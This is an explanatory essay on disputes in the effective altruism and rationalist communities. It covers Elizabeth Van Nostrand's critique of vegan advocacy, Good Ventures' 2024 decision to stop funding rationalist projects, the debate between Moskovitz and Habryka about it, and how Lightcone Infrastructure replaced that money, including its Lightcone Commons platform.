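Van Nostrand had critics and supporters on both forums. When she had earlier invited readers to change her mind about the health costs of veganism, the top-voted comment on each forum disagreed with her. Her later criticism drew support on both. On the EA Forum, a reader who had been vegan for 15 years agreed that people should weigh the costs of veganism as openly as those of any other way of doing good. A comment in *Tamay's Quick takes*, also on the EA Forum, cited her in contrasting vegan advocacy with more careful advocacy elsewhere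 in the movement.

In the LessWrong discussion of *EA Vegan Advocacy is not truthseeking, and it's everyone's problem*, one reader thought that people in AI safety had also begun to argue more loosely as they campaigned in public. The comment received many agreement votes, which puzzled another reader because the only example offered didn't seem to fit. One voter explained that their vote reflected a general impression of AI safety discussion on Twitter. Many people can vote to agree with a claim because they share an impression, even when nobody has given good evidence for it.

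### Leaving and staying

Around May 2024, Van Nostrand announced on Facebook that she had quit effective altruism. That October, in *Why I quit effective altruism and why Timothy Telleen-Lawton is staying* (2024), she introduced a podcast in which she and a friend each tried to persuade the other. She felt that people had ignored her warnings. In *Elizabeth and Timothy Podcast on values in Effective Altruism (Funded)*, she wrote that her posts about truth-seeking had brought many compliments but no concrete change she cared about. She also thought the movement recruited students irresponsibly.

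Telleen-Lawton had been an effective altruist since 2013 and had worked for several of the movement's organisations. He agreed that Van Nostrand was right to leave and said he would have done the same with her experience. But he thought the movement was ready for a renaissance and wanted to help repair it. In *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?*, Telleen-Lawton (2024) said he would challenge the movement to meet his standards of integrity, and would leave too if he lost hope that it could. In the comments he argued that institutions should put integrity ahead of power. He did not think effective altruists had been ready for the influence they had at the height of Sam Bankman-Fried's success. Bankman-Fried was a cryptocurrency billionaire and a major donor to the movement before a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

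The best counterargument on the EA Forum came from Ariel Simnegar, who wanted people to be honest about health but thought the suffering of farmed animals mattered far more. In the comments on *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?*, Simnegar would rather give the next million dollars to an animal welfare fund than to a foundation for improving how effective altruists reason. Simnegar had never heard a vegan advocate deny the trade-offs and suspected this case was isolated, but would reconsider if there were many more examples. Another commenter replied that people have a better chance of improving standards in their own movement than in anyone else's, and that after Bankman-Fried, effective altruists had particular reason to doubt that good ends excuse misleading people.

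Cheng, who then ran the EA Forum, replied at length on LessWrong. She broadly agreed with the criticism of vegan advocacy, but thought veganism was too tied to people's identities to reveal much about the rest of the movement. She also thought that Van Nostrand had an outdated picture of student recruitment, and had herself lapsed in truth-seeking by talking of "obvious lies that everyone knew". Van Nostrand offered to bet that within three years someone representing CEA would disown a major project begun under its new leadership. Cheng was open to betting but declined that bet because she had no idea which way it would go.

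The LessWrong discussion was much longer, but this is weak evidence that its users cared more, because Telleen-Lawton had told readers to comment there if they wanted Van Nostrand to see what they wrote. Simnegar's exchange on the EA Forum was about how much the problem mattered compared with animal suffering, while several people on LessWrong argued about whether effective altruists valued honesty enough. One of them thought that individual values explained only about a quarter of the difference between the movements, and that the way organisations and funding worked explained the rest.

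Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton continued the podcast. When they released *Can we rescue Effective Altruism?* (2025), they thanked one of their funders, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement.

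## Why the largest EA donor stopped funding rationalist projects

In June 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding several kinds of work, including rationalist community projects. Moskovitz then spent hours on the EA Forum arguing about the decision with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. They disagreed more about what a donor has to put up with to support useful work than about whether LessWrong was useful.

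### Who paid for LessWrong

Lightcone spent about $2.3 million a year between 2020 and early 2023, not counting construction at Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy paid for some of this with Good Ventures' money. Lightcone also received money linked to FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, until FTX collapsed in November 2022. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), was a third source of funding.

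Lightcone lost a donor in FTX's collapse and later had to settle with its bankruptcy estate. Tallinn and a related organisation provided $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on his future gifts. He expects to give Lightcone only half of what SFF's advisers recommend, until he has withheld $1.29 million.

Lightcone had helped build the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses to combine its advisers' recommendations. In late 2023 SFF announced a $21.29 million funding round, including $9.62 million recommended by Lightspeed Grants, a programme Lightcone ran. Habryka wanted Lightspeed to attract donors besides Tallinn. He says Open Philanthropy took six months to decide on his 2023 funding request, then told him it would fund only LessWrong. After that, he says, he largely stopped working on Lightspeed.

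One commenter doubted that Open Philanthropy's money would have made funding more diverse, since Tallinn was already willing to pay. Habryka replied that he had asked for help with running costs and development, not for money to give away. Moskovitz agreed with Habryka that there should be more donors, regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility.

### The announcement

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote on the EA Forum that Good Ventures was ending its funding for a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Good Ventures planned to increase its giving overall but would not enter new causes in the near term. Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and invited other donors to get in touch.

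He did not list the areas, so readers tried to work them out. One reader named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing and "digital minds" (research on whether AI systems could matter morally). Berger had described digital minds as a possible new area, not an existing one. Habryka added that Open Philanthropy could no longer make grants to Lightcone, even though Lightcone worked on AI risk, which remained a Good Ventures priority.

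Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, later confirmed that Good Ventures had stopped funding the area before Open Philanthropy decided whether to keep funding Lightcone. Rose did not know what Open Philanthropy would have decided. He thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, and Open Philanthropy's surveys of people in the field supported this view. But he guessed that extra money would achieve less there than at many other grantees, since users write most of the site's content.

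### What Moskovitz thought he was responsible for

Moskovitz believed that donors answer for what their money does, even when someone else chooses the grants. In 2019 he had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin and the grant was for unrelated work, but many people in the city held it against him, and a public statement barely helped. He had once proposed giving money to an independent organisation that could make controversial grants, but his team told him critics would still blame him.

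The Boudin case is good evidence that the public holds donors responsible for the distant consequences of their grants. It is weaker evidence for ending support for rationalist projects in particular, because the trouble came from a grant that nobody had reason to think was risky. Making fewer grants of every kind would reduce the danger of such unforeseen trouble, and Moskovitz said he had picked too many battles.

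Habryka thought Moskovitz was exaggerating the need to defend his giving. He argued that billionaires buy yachts without explaining themselves, so they can also fund good projects without explaining each one. But Moskovitz had a reason for stopping that did not depend on what other people thought. He no longer wanted to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed.

He also said that his attention, energy and political influence were more limited than his money. Several readers took this as a polite way to say he feared bad publicity. One reader pointed out that most of the previous year's hostile coverage had been about work Good Ventures was still funding. Moskovitz had encouraged the publicity interpretation by endorsing Habryka's guess that the cuts were about reputation, or about "weird" projects that created other burdens. He later retracted the endorsement, saying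 readers had ignored the second half of the guess.

He gave insect welfare as an example. He had thought about it for a long time and still wasn't convinced that it deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. Although the grants were small, supporting it therefore took effort he would rather put into other things. He was also anxious about retaliation for his political giving that year, but he believed in that work and was willing to accept the risk.

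Good Ventures already paid Open Philanthropy to evaluate grants, and Habryka asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy's staff judge whether Lightcone reduced AI risk. Moskovitz replied that he had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust the community by default, and added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." He had first tried to remove only the grants that caused problems, but he couldn't predict which ones those would be. That inability is his strongest reason for excluding a whole category. The exclusion also meant that good projects lost funding because of problems they had not caused.

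### Decoupling and the Manifest conference

Moskovitz's specific complaint about rationalists concerned decoupling, the habit of judging a claim or a piece of work separately from its associations and its author's other views. He thought decoupling had become a kind of purity test, and that rationalists welcomed people with extreme opinions as long as they also held one contrarian view that was true. Habryka said this confused being willing to consider someone's work with respecting the person. He said rationalists would not dismiss someone's work on one subject because of shunned opinions on another, but they were very selective about whom they came to respect.

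Much of the dispute was about Manifest, a conference on prediction markets that Lighthaven hosted in June 2024. The guests included the political writer Richard Hanania. In 2023, he had admitted writing for far-right websites under a pseudonym and had disavowed what he wrote. Critics thought that inviting such speakers made racist views more respectable. Defenders thought people should be able to hear and question someone without endorsing everything that person had written.

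Nathan Young, who writes on both forums, suspected that Moskovitz had Hanania in mind. He thought it was unfair to blame the rationalists, because Manifest was at least as much an effective altruism event as a rationalist one, and LessWrong was about as edgy as the EA Forum. He also believed that more of Manifest's money had come from Open Philanthropy than from SFF. Moskovitz replied that rationalists were the ones who made room for such people, even in spaces that weren't their own. He cited an unnamed recent EA Forum post as a stark example.

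If Young was right about the money, the case against rationalists was weaker, but Moskovitz had a stronger reason to leave, since he would have been helping to pay for the sort of platform he objected to. Habryka largely agreed with Moskovitz about what a forum like LessWrong would tolerate, but unlike Moskovitz, he wanted to be responsible for it. He wrote that platforms that work properly nearly always host people their creators find despicable, and that he had found many LessWrong users despicable himself. He saw his job as letting others form their own opinions of them.

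Manifest probably doesn't explain the whole withdrawal. Moskovitz said he had deferred to others for a long time before it became too much, and the cuts also affected work on shrimp and wild animals, which had nothing to do with the conference.

He suggested that rationalists find donors who share their approach, and said their community did not have to be tied to everything else effective altruists do. An animal advocate in the thread preferred that the movement stay open to strange ideas, and said charities worried about their image could distance themselves from it.

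A later commenter, who admitted knowing little about the dispute's background, thought that talk of reputation had hidden a moral disagreement. The commenter's view was that people who object to racism often say it will put others off, to avoid an endless argument about what counts as racist, and that their opponents can then accuse them of caring more about appearances than the truth. This was a guess about Moskovitz's motives, but it fits his remark about platforms better than a concern with publicity alone does.

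### What Habryka thought the movement would lose

Habryka wanted Good Ventures to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, which both sides wanted to reduce. He described the new policy as a blacklist of "methods, associations or conclusions", and said excluding a whole community was extreme even by the standards of ordinary philanthropy. Moskovitz said he would rather give up potential value than remain responsible for the community, even if funding it had positive expected value, so a better estimate of LessWrong's impact would not have settled the argument.

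Habryka told Moskovitz that he thought Good Ventures' grants as a whole were quite bad for the world, though he expected most readers to disagree. He still hoped they could cooperate where their aims overlapped.

Habryka feared more broadly that researchers would avoid questions that might have embarrassing answers. He argued that people who hope to control advanced AI should want to know whether it has interests of its own. A commenter who worked on animal issues similarly said that projects such as stunning shrimp before slaughter could get funding only because effective altruists had once been willing to explore odd ideas, and that research on wild animals now looked like ordinary science. An opposing commenter, whose educated friends found AI welfare bizarre, thought it would be easy to write a hostile article about rich technologists who cared more about imaginary robots than suffering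 people.

Habryka also claimed that unusual research had drawn in other major donors, including Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz doubted that Open Philanthropy's grants were needed to attract them, and thought a different approach might have brought in more donors. Neither had a good way to test these claims.

Good Ventures reversed part of the decision on 1 October 2025. According to an update added to Berger's announcement that day, Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider more proposals, case by case, on right-of-centre AI policy and in a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-term future. The change on digital minds supports Habryka's view that the subject belonged with AI safety, though Moskovitz had always said it was worthwhile and that he hoped another donor would fund it.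 The update did not restore funding for the rationalist community. Habryka later argued on Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton's podcast that concern about reputation had constrained Open Philanthropy since 2023 or early 2024. Open Philanthropy replied in writing instead of sending a guest.

### How Lightcone replaced the money

Lightcone now depends mainly on individual donors. It used $3.1 million in donations in 2025. About $1.7 million went to LessWrong and other projects, and about $400,000 covered Lighthaven's costs beyond its $3.2 million in revenue. The remaining $1 million went to a mortgage interest payment on Lighthaven that Lightcone had postponed from the year before.

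Habryka wanted to raise $3 million for 2026, but said $2 million would keep things running as before. Below about $1.4 million, he expected to close Lightcone, sell Lighthaven and move LessWrong's content elsewhere. By June 2026, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, just above that minimum. The total was probably higher, since donors could also give in other ways and SFF had promised to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, but the match was halved because of Tallinn's advance for the FTX settlement.

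Another reason SFF could not easily replace Open Philanthropy is that about half of its advisers have had to abstain from recommending money for Lightcone, because Lightcone's staff are friends with many of the people SFF recruits. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave Lightcone a grant in 2025, but Habryka did not expect another because the fund was becoming part of CEA and getting new leaders, who he thought would worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

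Some people inside the rationalist community also argued against donating. Mikhail Samin, a former donor, objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By Samin's account, Habryka was also willing to rent the venue, perhaps at a higher price, to AI companies recruiting people to make their systems more powerful. Some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they heard this. Much like Moskovitz, they had paid for a platform and then disliked who used it.

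Samin also accused Habryka of passing on another group's plans after Samin had shared them to help the two groups coordinate. Habryka replied that he had not agreed to any conditions before hearing the information. Commenters found the episode hard to judge because Samin did not say who the group was or what it had planned. One commenter, who also advised against donating, still found Samin's case unpersuasive.

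Samin argued that a website should not need many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Lightcone spends much more than it would take just to keep LessWrong online, but most of its costs are salaries, and its staff also moderate the site, write new software and take on outside projects. In 2025 these projects included the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how advanced AI might develop. A donor who values only the forum therefore has more reason to agree with Samin than one who also values the other projects.

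### Lightcone Commons

In the summer of 2026, Habryka launched a platform meant to make projects less dependent on any single donor. He wrote in the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), that he expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round and hoped to run a new round every three months. Donors can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust, and they can see where their money would go before committing it.

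When two donors want to fund the same project, the software divides the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has a budget of $3 million and would contribute up to $100,000 to a project, while the other has $1 million and would contribute up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. The second donor then covers the last $50,000 alone. This discourages donors from waiting for someone else to pay for a project they all like.

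On the Lightcone Commons platform, no donor can block another's grants. Lightcone complains on the platform's website that funders often police their grantees' associations and care more about publicity than impact, which is close to what Habryka told Moskovitz in 2024. Yet *Lightcone Commons* names Moskovitz, alongside Tallinn, as one of the biggest funders in the first round. Habryka called the list tentative and let donors withdraw at any time, so Moskovitz may not have given money. If he did, that would be consistent with his earlier position, because the platform lets him control his own grants while other donors take responsibility for theirs.

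It would also mean that some of his money reached Lightcone. Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 2% going to evaluators and 3% to the platform. On $20 million in grants, the platform would receive $600,000, or 30% of the $2 million Lightcone said it needed for 2026. Any discounts for large donors would reduce that amount.

By November 2026 the first round's grants had been decided. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), written by an evaluator, describes the platform as a complement to SFF, not a replacement. But the platform's donors are not all new or fully independent of Lightcone. The Long-Term Future Fund, which Habryka helps manage, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which is now a Lightcone programme, planned to contribute about $2 million each.

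In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worried that funding was becoming as freewheeling as in 2022, when FTX let many people give away its money. He asked how Lightcone Commons could avoid repeating that period's mistakes. In the comments, he and Austin Chen, who also works on AI safety funding, discussed better ways to handle complaints about people in the community. Young wanted a system for reporting problems but didn't know how to create one without making people afraid to speak.

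Far more money may come from staff at AI companies. At the end of 2025, Habryka predicted that if Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $300 billion, its employees would be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. He expected them to manage only about half of that, because programmes able to distribute so much would take time to build. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) noted in November that Anthropic had gone public, but Habryka's figure is still a forecast. Chen also suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz had much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in the industry could shrink all these sources of money at once.
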